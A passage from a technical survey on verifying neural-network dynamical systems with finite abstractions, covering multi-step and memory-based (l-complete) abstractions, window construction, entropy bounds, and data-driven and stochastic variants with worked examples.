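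A second result from the same experiments applies better here. Beyer and colleagues tested both block sizes, single operations and large blocks, with two ways of representing abstract states. Cartesian abstraction considers each condition separately and records which are certain to hold. Boolean abstraction also records which combinations of conditions are possible, and is slower to compute. Large blocks with Cartesian abstraction solved none of the programs because they lost too much precision. Single operations with Boolean abstraction solved only five because computing so many precise states took too long.

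A box around the image of a cell is similar to Cartesian abstraction, since it bounds each variable separately. The image usually becomes more bent and stretched as k grows, so a box around it touches more cells that the image misses. Longer transitions may therefore require a more precise shape for R_k(q), such as the star sets in the taxiing experiment.

Large blocks avoid the problem of intermediate steps because a program that reaches an error stops there. Beyer and colleagues prove that the merged program can reach the error exactly when the original can. For a network, the running minimum described earlier also avoids the problem, because it still records a violation after the trajectory has left the unsafe region.

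### Following cells without returning to the grid

In later work on the braking car, Akinwande and colleagues use the same 10,000 cells, but only as starting sets. They bound the states reachable from each cell step by step, for up to 238 steps, without rounding the bounds to whole cells. Where the bounds are too loose, they split the starting cell, usually into at most 36 pieces. They can also stop the forward computation partway and work backwards from the obstacle to show that the car can't reach it in the time left.

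At 20 Hz, this decided every cell. Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions from the other 3,464, one more than Cai and colleagues had found. So 3,867 of the 3,868 cells that the three-step graph had left undecided were false alarms. The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on those undecided cells and less than 10 on the 2,669 cells that the three-step graph had proved safe. Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that their result is sound against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

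Geng and colleagues also propagate boxes from each starting cell and split the cells whose safety they can't decide. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, they split it along the estimated boundary between them. They split the other cells along the state variable that most affects the controller's actions. For a four-variable cart-pole system, this left 8.18 percent of the initial set undecided, compared with 21.88 percent when they halved every variable with the same computing budget.

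Unrolling made a large difference to the grid method but contributed almost nothing to Akinwande and colleagues' result. They tried it on the cells that step-by-step bounds and splitting had left undecided, and it settled three. Backward analysis then settled the remaining 3,774. They haven't yet determined why unrolling helped so little.

The equations of motion suggest one possible reason. Apart from braking, a step changes the distance d and the speed v by a linear map with the matrix

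A = [[1, −0.05], [0, 1]].

For this matrix, |A|^t and |A^t| are equal for every t, so enclosing the state in a box after each step adds no wrapping error to the motion itself. Unrolling could therefore recover only the connection between the car's state and its braking over several steps. In the grid method, it also removed two of every three roundings to whole cells, which probably produced most of the gain there.

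## Abstractions whose states remember past cells

A k-step abstraction removes some spurious paths by skipping intermediate steps. A finite abstraction can instead keep every step and record in each state which cells the path came through. For the map x + 0.3, it can then rule out the spurious path 0 → 1 → 2 by omitting the arrow from cell 1 to cell 2 for paths that have just come from cell 0, and keeping it for paths that were already in cell 1.

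A memory-ℓ abstraction uses the last ℓ cells of a path as its abstract state. A run of ℓ + 1 consecutive cells is a window, and a window is realised if some state in its first cell visits all its cells in order. The transition rule is:

extend the history q_1, …, q_ℓ by a cell q_{ℓ+1} only if the window q_1, …, q_{ℓ+1} is realised.

The new abstract state is then q_2, …, q_{ℓ+1}. A path of ℓ steps or fewer must be realised as a whole. With ℓ = 1, the abstract state is the current cell, and the rule gives the ordinary graph with exact transitions.

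The idea comes from control theory, where some sensors can only report which of a few regions the state is in. In the 1980s Jan Willems called a system l-complete if a sequence belongs to it whenever the system allows every stretch of l + 1 symbols in that sequence. Moor and Raisch turned this into a method for building finite abstractions in 1999. Schmuck and Raisch (2014), in *Asynchronous l-Complete Approximations*, describe the method as a game of dominoes. Each domino carries a stretch of l + 1 symbols that the real system produces, and a player may add a domino if its first l symbols match the last l symbols already on the table. The sequences a player can lay form the smallest l-complete set that contains every real sequence, so Schmuck and Raisch call this set the strongest l-complete approximation.

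One example is a system that repeats aab forever, starting anywhere in the cycle or with one extra a. Two-symbol dominoes (aa, ab and ba) allow the impossible sequence baaab. Three-symbol dominoes include aaa, which occurs only at the very start of a real sequence, but if any domino may be used at any time, aaa can be laid repeatedly. With four symbols, the only domino that begins with aaa is aaab, and no domino ends in aaa, so nothing can come before aaab and memory 3 is exact. The problem with aaa can also arise in a network, because a window counts as realised even if it occurs only from states that trajectories never return to.

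### Soundness and tightness

For any trajectory x(0), x(1), …, let q_t be the cell that contains x(t). The state x(t) follows the window q_t, …, q_{t+ℓ}, so every window along the trajectory is realised and the abstraction allows the path q_0, q_1, …. The same holds with disturbances, as long as a window counts as realised whenever some state follows it under some allowed disturbances.

Increasing the memory from ℓ to ℓ + 1 never adds paths, because if a state x follows a window of ℓ + 2 cells, then x follows the first ℓ + 1 of them and f(x) follows the last ℓ + 1. Once ℓ reaches the number of steps being considered, no spurious paths of that length remain.

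A memory-ℓ abstraction is also at least as tight as the ℓ-step abstraction with exact transitions when the two are compared at multiples of ℓ steps. Suppose the memory-ℓ abstraction contains the path q_0, q_1, …, q_{mℓ}. Since the window from q_0 to q_ℓ is realised, some state in q_0 is in q_ℓ after ℓ steps, so the ℓ-step graph has an arrow from q_0 to q_ℓ. The same argument gives an arrow from q_ℓ to q_{2ℓ}, and so on up to q_{mℓ}.

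An abstraction with memory 4 can be strictly tighter than the 4-step graph. After eight steps of x + 0.3 from cell 0, trajectories are in cells 2 and 3, but the 4-step graph also reaches cell 4 through two arrows that each advance two cells. A trajectory can advance two cells in four steps only if it advances, stays, stays and advances. Repeating that sequence puts two advances in a row, which x + 0.3 never makes. Memory 4 also constrains the windows that cross the join between the two arrows, so it allows only cells 2 and 3.

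### Ten steps of x + 0.3 with memory

For x + 0.3 with unit cells, a window of ℓ + 1 cells amounts to a pattern of ℓ moves, each either "stay" or "advance". With ℓ = 4 there are 16 conceivable patterns, and trajectories realise five:

| Starting position within the cell | Next four moves |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | stay, stay, stay, advance |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | stay, stay, advance, stay |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | stay, advance, stay, stay |
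| 0.7 to 0.8 | advance, stay, stay, stay |
| 0.8 to 1 | advance, stay, stay, advance |

No pattern has four stays, so a path can no longer remain in a cell forever. The graph is therefore enough to prove, without a ranking function, that trajectories leave cell 0. Successive advances must be three or four steps apart, so over a long run every path averages between a quarter and a third of a cell per step. The true speed is 0.3. In the one-step graph, the speed can be anything from zero to one cell per step.

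These are the results for ten steps from cell 0:

| ℓ | Realised move patterns | Paths allowed | Final cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 11 (0 to 10) |
| 2 | 3 | 144 | 6 (0 to 5) |
| 3 | 4 | 60 | 5 (0 to 4) |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 3 (2 to 4) |
| 9 | 10 | 12 | 3 (2 to 4) |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 (cell 3) |

Memory ℓ = 4 removes 1,008 of the 1,014 spurious paths. Increasing ℓ from 4 to 9 removes only four more and does not change the set of final cells. Two spurious paths remain at ℓ = 9, one ending in cell 2 and one in cell 4. The path ending in cell 4 is the one from the discussion of short fragments, in which every run of nine steps is possible on its own.

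### Memory as a finer partition

Remembering past cells narrows where a state can lie within its current cell. With ℓ = 2, a state in cell 1 that came from cell 0 lies in [1, 1.3), and one that was already in cell 1 lies in [1.3, 2). This has the same effect as cutting cell 1 at 1.3. Setting ℓ = 3 adds a cut at 1.6, and ℓ = 4 adds one at 1.9. The cuts at 1.3 and 1.6 are the same two that counterexample-guided refinement made.

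Each additional remembered cell adds another cut, at 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7. At ℓ = 10, each current cell has nine cuts and ten histories, and each history places the state in an interval of width 0.1. Cells of that width map exactly onto one another, as shown earlier, so each history has one possible continuation and no spurious path of any length remains. Cutting every cell into tenths gives the same number of abstract states and the same precision.

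For any deterministic f, a memory-ℓ abstraction is an ordinary one-step abstraction on smaller cells. Each smaller cell is a piece of an original cell q_0, containing the states that next visit the same sequence of cells q_1, …, q_{ℓ−1}. The pieces do not overlap because each state has only one future. There is an exact arrow from the piece for q_0, …, q_{ℓ−1} to the piece for q_1, …, q_ℓ if and only if some state follows all of q_0, …, q_ℓ, which is the memory rule. The earlier bound on how far a path can stray therefore still applies, with the largest piece diameter in place of the largest cell diameter.

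Sorting a cell's states by the cells they came from, as in the x + 0.3 example, gives separate pieces only if f never sends two states to the same place. The tent map, with its interval cut at 1/2, sends each half onto the whole interval, so knowing the previous cell does not narrow down the position in the current one.

Memory shrinks the pieces only where states in the same cell go on to visit different cells. Under x/2 + 1, all the states in a cell visit the same sequence of cells, so extra memory changes nothing. There are no spurious paths to remove, but cells that straddle the edge of a forbidden set still count as unsafe. Locating trajectories more precisely relative to that edge requires moving or adding cell boundaries.

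No finite memory is exact for x + a if a is irrational. For any ℓ there are finitely many patterns of moves to remember, so a long enough path must repeat one. The graph then also contains a path that repeats the moves between the two occurrences forever. Each repetition takes the same number of steps and advances the same whole number of cells, so the path's average speed is rational. Every real trajectory has average speed a, so the path eventually falls behind or runs ahead of all of them.

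### Remembering compared with splitting

*Comparing Asynchronous l-Complete Approximations and Quotient Based Abstractions* (Schmuck, Tabuada and Raisch, 2015) compares abstractions that remember past symbols with quotient-based abstractions, which improve precision by dividing the state space into more suitable cells. The two methods were developed for different situations. An engineer with full access to the state can choose cells to fit the specification. If a sensor only detects when the state crosses certain thresholds, the symbols are fixed in advance, and the engineer can improve precision only by making the abstraction remember more of them.

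Schmuck and colleagues allow a history to include the steps before a state, the steps after it, or some of each. They find that either method can give the tighter abstraction, depending on the original system, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the two abstractions to coincide.

The equivalence above assumed a deterministic f without inputs, so this does not contradict it. With control inputs or disturbances, one state can have several futures and belong to several histories at once, so sorting states by their futures no longer produces separate cells. For a neural dynamics model without inputs, the choice between memory and splitting is mainly practical. With memory, testing windows produces the pieces automatically, while splitting lets the analyst put cells anywhere, including along the edge of a forbidden set.

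A companion paper, *Constructing (Bi)Similar Finite State Abstractions using Asynchronous l-Complete Approximations* (Schmuck and Raisch, 2014), proves that the memory abstraction simulates the original system, meaning that it can match every move the system makes, one at a time. The two are bisimilar (each can match the other's moves) if and only if the original system is l-complete and its state space satisfies a further condition.

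The companion paper also covers abstractions that record a new symbol only when the state leaves its current region, which is useful for slow systems. If a trajectory spends 40 steps in each cell, the cells at the last four steps are usually all the same and add little information. If the abstraction records only changes of cell, four symbols cover four different cells. But the history no longer shows how long the trajectory stayed in each cell. Yang and colleagues lost the same information when they deleted self-loops from their handwriting graph.

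### Building the windows for a network

Testing every conceivable run of ℓ + 1 cells would be hopeless, since a grid of 10,000 cells has a trillion runs of three. An analyst can instead lengthen the windows one cell at a time:

1. Compute the one-step arrows, which are the windows of two cells.
2. Join any two windows where the last cells of one match the first cells of the other, leaving out one cell at each end. Each join gives a candidate that is one cell longer.
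3. Simulate the network from many states, and keep every candidate that a simulation follows.
4. For each remaining candidate, ask a solver whether any state follows it. Discard the candidate only if the solver proves that none does.
5. Return to step 2 until the windows have ℓ + 1 cells.

The result is sound because a candidate remains if the solver runs out of time. A loose solver leaves more spurious windows but never deletes a real one. Step 2 saves work by skipping any candidate that contains a discarded window.

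For x + 0.3, the solver discards advance–advance from four candidate patterns of two moves in the first round, advance–stay–advance from five candidates in the second, and the pattern with four stays from six candidates in the third. These three refutations reduce the number of ten-step paths in the graph from 1,024 to 16.

Some spurious paths require longer windows to remove than others. In the tent map cut at 0.6, the spurious path R → R → L → L survives with ℓ = 2, because trajectories follow both R → R → L and R → L → L, but is removed with ℓ = 3.

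The analyst can store, with each history h, a set P(h) that contains every state in which the history can end. To extend h by a cell q, the verifier bounds the network's output on P(h) and intersects the result with q. If the intersection is empty, the extended history is impossible. Each query uses one copy of the network instead of a stack of ℓ copies, and P(h) is often much smaller than the whole cell, which tightens the bounds. However, as in recursive analysis, enclosing P(h) in a simple shape at every step adds some wrapping error.

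On the mountain-car grid from Peper and colleagues' guide, each of the 10,000 cells had an average of 4.37 successors when the bounds were polytopes. This gives about 43,700 two-cell histories, and extending them all requires computing about 43,700 network bounds instead of 10,000. If every cell had the average number of successors, extending them would produce about 190,000 candidate three-cell histories.

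The equations of motion alone rule out some windows, whatever the network does. In Cai and colleagues' braking-car experiment, for example, every car in the slowest row of cells stops within three steps, so it cannot enter a new cell on the fourth. With ℓ = 4, a path that stays in this row could move towards the obstacle only in its first three steps, so the false drift that made the one-step graph fail would end after those steps. In the faster rows, the analyst would still need to bound the controller to find the impossible windows.

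### How the number of windows grows

The size of a memory abstraction depends on the number of windows that trajectories realise. For x + 0.3, there are ℓ + 1 windows from each cell up to ℓ = 9, and ten for larger ℓ. For x/2 + 1, there is one window per cell at every ℓ. The tent map cut at 1/2 has 2^ℓ windows per cell, so each extra cell of memory doubles the size of the abstraction. The memory is useless here because the one-step graph has no spurious paths.

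Topological entropy measures this kind of growth. At a given resolution, two trajectories of n steps are distinguishable if they are farther apart than the resolution at some step. The entropy is the exponential growth rate of the number of distinguishable trajectories as n increases, in the limit of ever finer resolution. It is zero for x + 0.3 and log 2 for the tent map.

If two trajectories are more than one cell diameter apart at some step, they are in different cells at that step and follow different windows. So there are at least as many windows as there are trajectories distinguishable at the grid's resolution. For a network with positive entropy on a fine grid, the number of windows must therefore grow exponentially with ℓ, no matter how they are constructed.

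With d state variables and a Lipschitz constant L ≥ 1, the entropy is at most d log L. For L = 1.2 and two variables, the number of distinguishable trajectories can grow by a factor of up to 1.44 per step, or about 38 over ten steps. Memory therefore adds the most states where the network expands distances, which is also where jumps between cells cause the largest errors. Where the network contracts distances, memory adds few states, but the errors stay bounded without it. Memory seems most useful for a map that preserves distances, such as x + 0.3, because the number of windows grows slowly while the errors of the one-step graph keep adding up.

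An analyst can also keep longer histories in some parts of the state space than in others. If only some histories lead to false alarms, only those need to be lengthened.

### Windows learned from samples

Several methods build memory abstractions from recorded or simulated trajectories alone, without a verifier. Banse, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, count how often each sequence of cells appears. To estimate the probability that a history continues to a given cell, they divide the count of the extended sequence by the count of the history. The result is a Markov chain whose states are histories of ℓ cells. They increase ℓ until two successive chains allow nearly the same sequences of a given length.

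Their opening example shows that sampling can both add spurious sequences and miss real ones. The state space has two cells, a and b. Some states in a move to a thin line inside b, and every state on that line moves straight back to a. All other states in b stay in b. A randomly chosen state in b almost surely misses the line, so a chain built from single sampled steps has no transition from b to a. The chain contains the spurious sequence abb and lacks the real sequence aba. Anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that no trajectory returns from b to a. With memory 2, sampled trajectories that start in a include the return, which removes both errors.

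Banse and colleagues prove a convergence result for deterministic systems. They assume that f is continuous on a compact state space and that any two trajectories that visit the same cells forever approach each other. The memory-ℓ chain then produces the same sequences of cells as the original system with a small perturbation added at each step. The perturbation is at most the diameter of the largest piece in the implicit partition, and it goes to zero as ℓ grows. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the earlier result that every abstract path traces a pseudo-orbit. The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly, and Banse and colleagues leave the effect of finite samples for later work.

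One of their test systems rotates a point around a circle by an irrational angle θ and outputs 0 when the point is between 0 and θ, and 1 otherwise. This is the irrational shift in another form, because the system outputs 0 exactly when the last step completed a turn. In their experiments, the chains approached the true behaviour as ℓ increased, although no finite ℓ is exact. The method also worked on the second system, which chose at random between two linear maps at each step, although the theorem does not cover it.

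The rotation also shows why a window missing from the sample may still be possible. In the run that Banse and colleagues print, the first 20 outputs are 0111 repeated five times. If that pattern repeated forever, a quarter of all outputs would be 0, but the long-run fraction is θ/2π, which is irrational. The pattern must therefore eventually break and produce a window that the first 20 steps do not contain. An analyst who treated every unseen window as impossible would wrongly exclude it.

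More samples make this kind of mistake less likely without excluding it. If one starting state in a thousand follows a certain window, 1,000 independent samples miss it with a probability of 37 percent, and 5,000 samples with a probability of 0.7 percent. Suppose there are W possible windows. By adding up the chances of missing each one, the probability that N samples miss at least one window of probability p or more is at most

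W(1 − p)^N.

For W = 1,000 and p = 0.001, 14,000 samples bring this below 0.1 percent. The statement does not cover windows rarer than p, and one of those may lead to the forbidden set. It also applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. If the analyst samples starting states uniformly, the states reached a hundred steps later will usually have a different distribution, and a window that is rare at the start may be common by then.

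*Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2022) also combines memory with sampled data. According to Banse and colleagues, its setting is non-probabilistic and it bounds the sampling error. Such a bound can support a high-confidence claim that most trajectories behave safely. Proving that all of them do requires the solver step above, which an analyst can use when the network's weights are available.

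*Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (Banse, Romao and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that adds memory only where it helps. The algorithm starts with one abstract state per cell. In each round, it tries splitting each abstract state according to the next cell its trajectories visit, and it keeps the split that changes the model's predictions most. It measures the change by how much probability has to move to turn one model's distribution over sequences into the other's. Each unit of probability moved between two sequences that share their first n cells is weighted by 2^(−n), so early differences count most. For sequences of length k over s symbols, standard optimisation methods need at least about s^(2k) operations to compute this measure, and the paper's recursive algorithm needs about s^(k+1).

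The test case was an electron in electric and magnetic fields, with four state variables and a box-shaped obstacle. The algorithm estimated what fraction of starting states avoid the obstacle for up to eight steps. It started from three cells (the obstacle, the region beyond it and everything else). With 15 abstract states, it gave better estimates than a uniform grid of 81 blocks. With 31 states and a well-chosen confidence threshold, it matched the true fraction almost all the way to eight steps. A looser threshold sometimes made it overestimate the safe fraction, which is the dangerous kind of error.

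Memory may not explain all of this result. The initial three cells follow the obstacle's edges exactly, while the uniform grid isn't aligned with them and counts any block that touches the obstacle as unsafe. If the grid spans the region from which Banse and colleagues drew starting states, six of its nine position blocks touch the obstacle. Two-thirds of the starting states then count as unsafe before the electron moves, although the obstacle covers only a tenth of the positions. A grid aligned with the obstacle would have been a fairer comparison.

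Banse and colleagues prove that their model can produce every sequence of cells that the system produces with positive probability. The proof assumes that f is invertible and that every abstract state has a positive probability of appearing in the samples. ReLU networks are often not invertible, because they can send many states to the same output. The guarantee also doesn't cover sequences that occur with probability zero, such as the one produced by the single trajectory of min(2x, 1) that never leaves 0.

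### Random dynamics

If the next state is partly random, analysts usually want probabilities as well as a list of possible paths. The standard abstraction is a Markov chain on the cells, in which the current cell alone determines the probabilities for the next one. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) shows that the true sequence of cells is generally not Markov, even when the underlying sequence of states is.

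In their example, a point moves around a circle by a quarter turn plus a random amount of up to a twentieth of a turn. The point can move from cell A_2 to cell A_1 with positive probability, but not if it was in A_1 just before A_2. Where the point can be within A_2 depends on the previous cell, and so does where it can go next. A Markov chain on the cells still gives the sequence A_1, A_2, A_1 a positive probability, for the same reason that the graph of x + 0.3 contains the path 0 → 1 → 2.

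With noise, memory cannot divide the cells as it does for a deterministic map. The same state in A_1 may move to A_1 on one occasion and A_2 on another, so no set of states "will go to A_2". The domino game still gives the windows that are possible for some values of the noise, but not their probabilities.

Banse and colleagues estimate, for each history of ℓ cells, the probability of each next cell when the system has settled into its long-run distribution. They apply these probabilities repeatedly to predict the distribution of the state at a later step k. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of states. If the error is 0.01, the predicted probability of being in a forbidden set is off by at most 0.01.

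Their bound uses the system's transfer operator, which moves a probability distribution forward by one step. Let e < 1 be the factor by which the slowest-decaying pattern in the distribution shrinks at each step. Let d be the largest error in representing the m slowest patterns with the given cells and memory, and let r bound the decay factors of all the other patterns. Write C for the size of the initial distribution relative to the long-run one, E_0 for the initial error, and j = k − ℓ + 1. Then the error at step k is at most the smaller of

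E_0 + (m·e·d + r)·C·(1 − e^j)/(1 − e) and C·e^j.

The first expression adds up each step's projection error in the same kind of geometric sum as the earlier bound for pseudo-orbits. The second shrinks with time because the true and predicted distributions both approach the same long-run distribution. This second expression requires the system to have a single long-run distribution, and the bound also needs some technical conditions on the operator. Banse and colleagues acknowledge that the computed bounds are often above 1. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so such a bound gives no information.

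They measured the actual error over 100 steps on a two-dimensional linear system with Gaussian noise, using probabilities estimated from one simulated run of 100,000 steps. With a fixed partition of 25 cells, increasing the memory ℓ from 1 to 2 and then to 3 reduced the error at most time steps. They then compared a partition of 729 cells with memory 1 to one of 81 cells with memory 2, both of which need 531,441 transition probabilities (729² = 81³). The coarser partition with the longer memory gave the better approximation.

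Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how general this is. A run of 100,000 steps can show at most 100,000 different transitions, less than a fifth of the entries in either model, so some of the measured error may come from sampling. The finer partition also adds precision only inside the square [−1, 1]², where the state spends about 16 percent of its time, judging by the long-run distribution that Banse and colleagues report. A grid of 729 cells spread over the region the system visits might have done better.

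Banse and colleagues leave open the question of which systems are guaranteed to benefit from more memory. For deterministic windows, more memory never makes the abstraction worse, because it can only remove paths from a set that already contains all the real ones. But when probabilities are estimated, a longer history can move a predicted probability away from the true one as well as towards it, and each extra cell of memory leaves fewer samples for each history.
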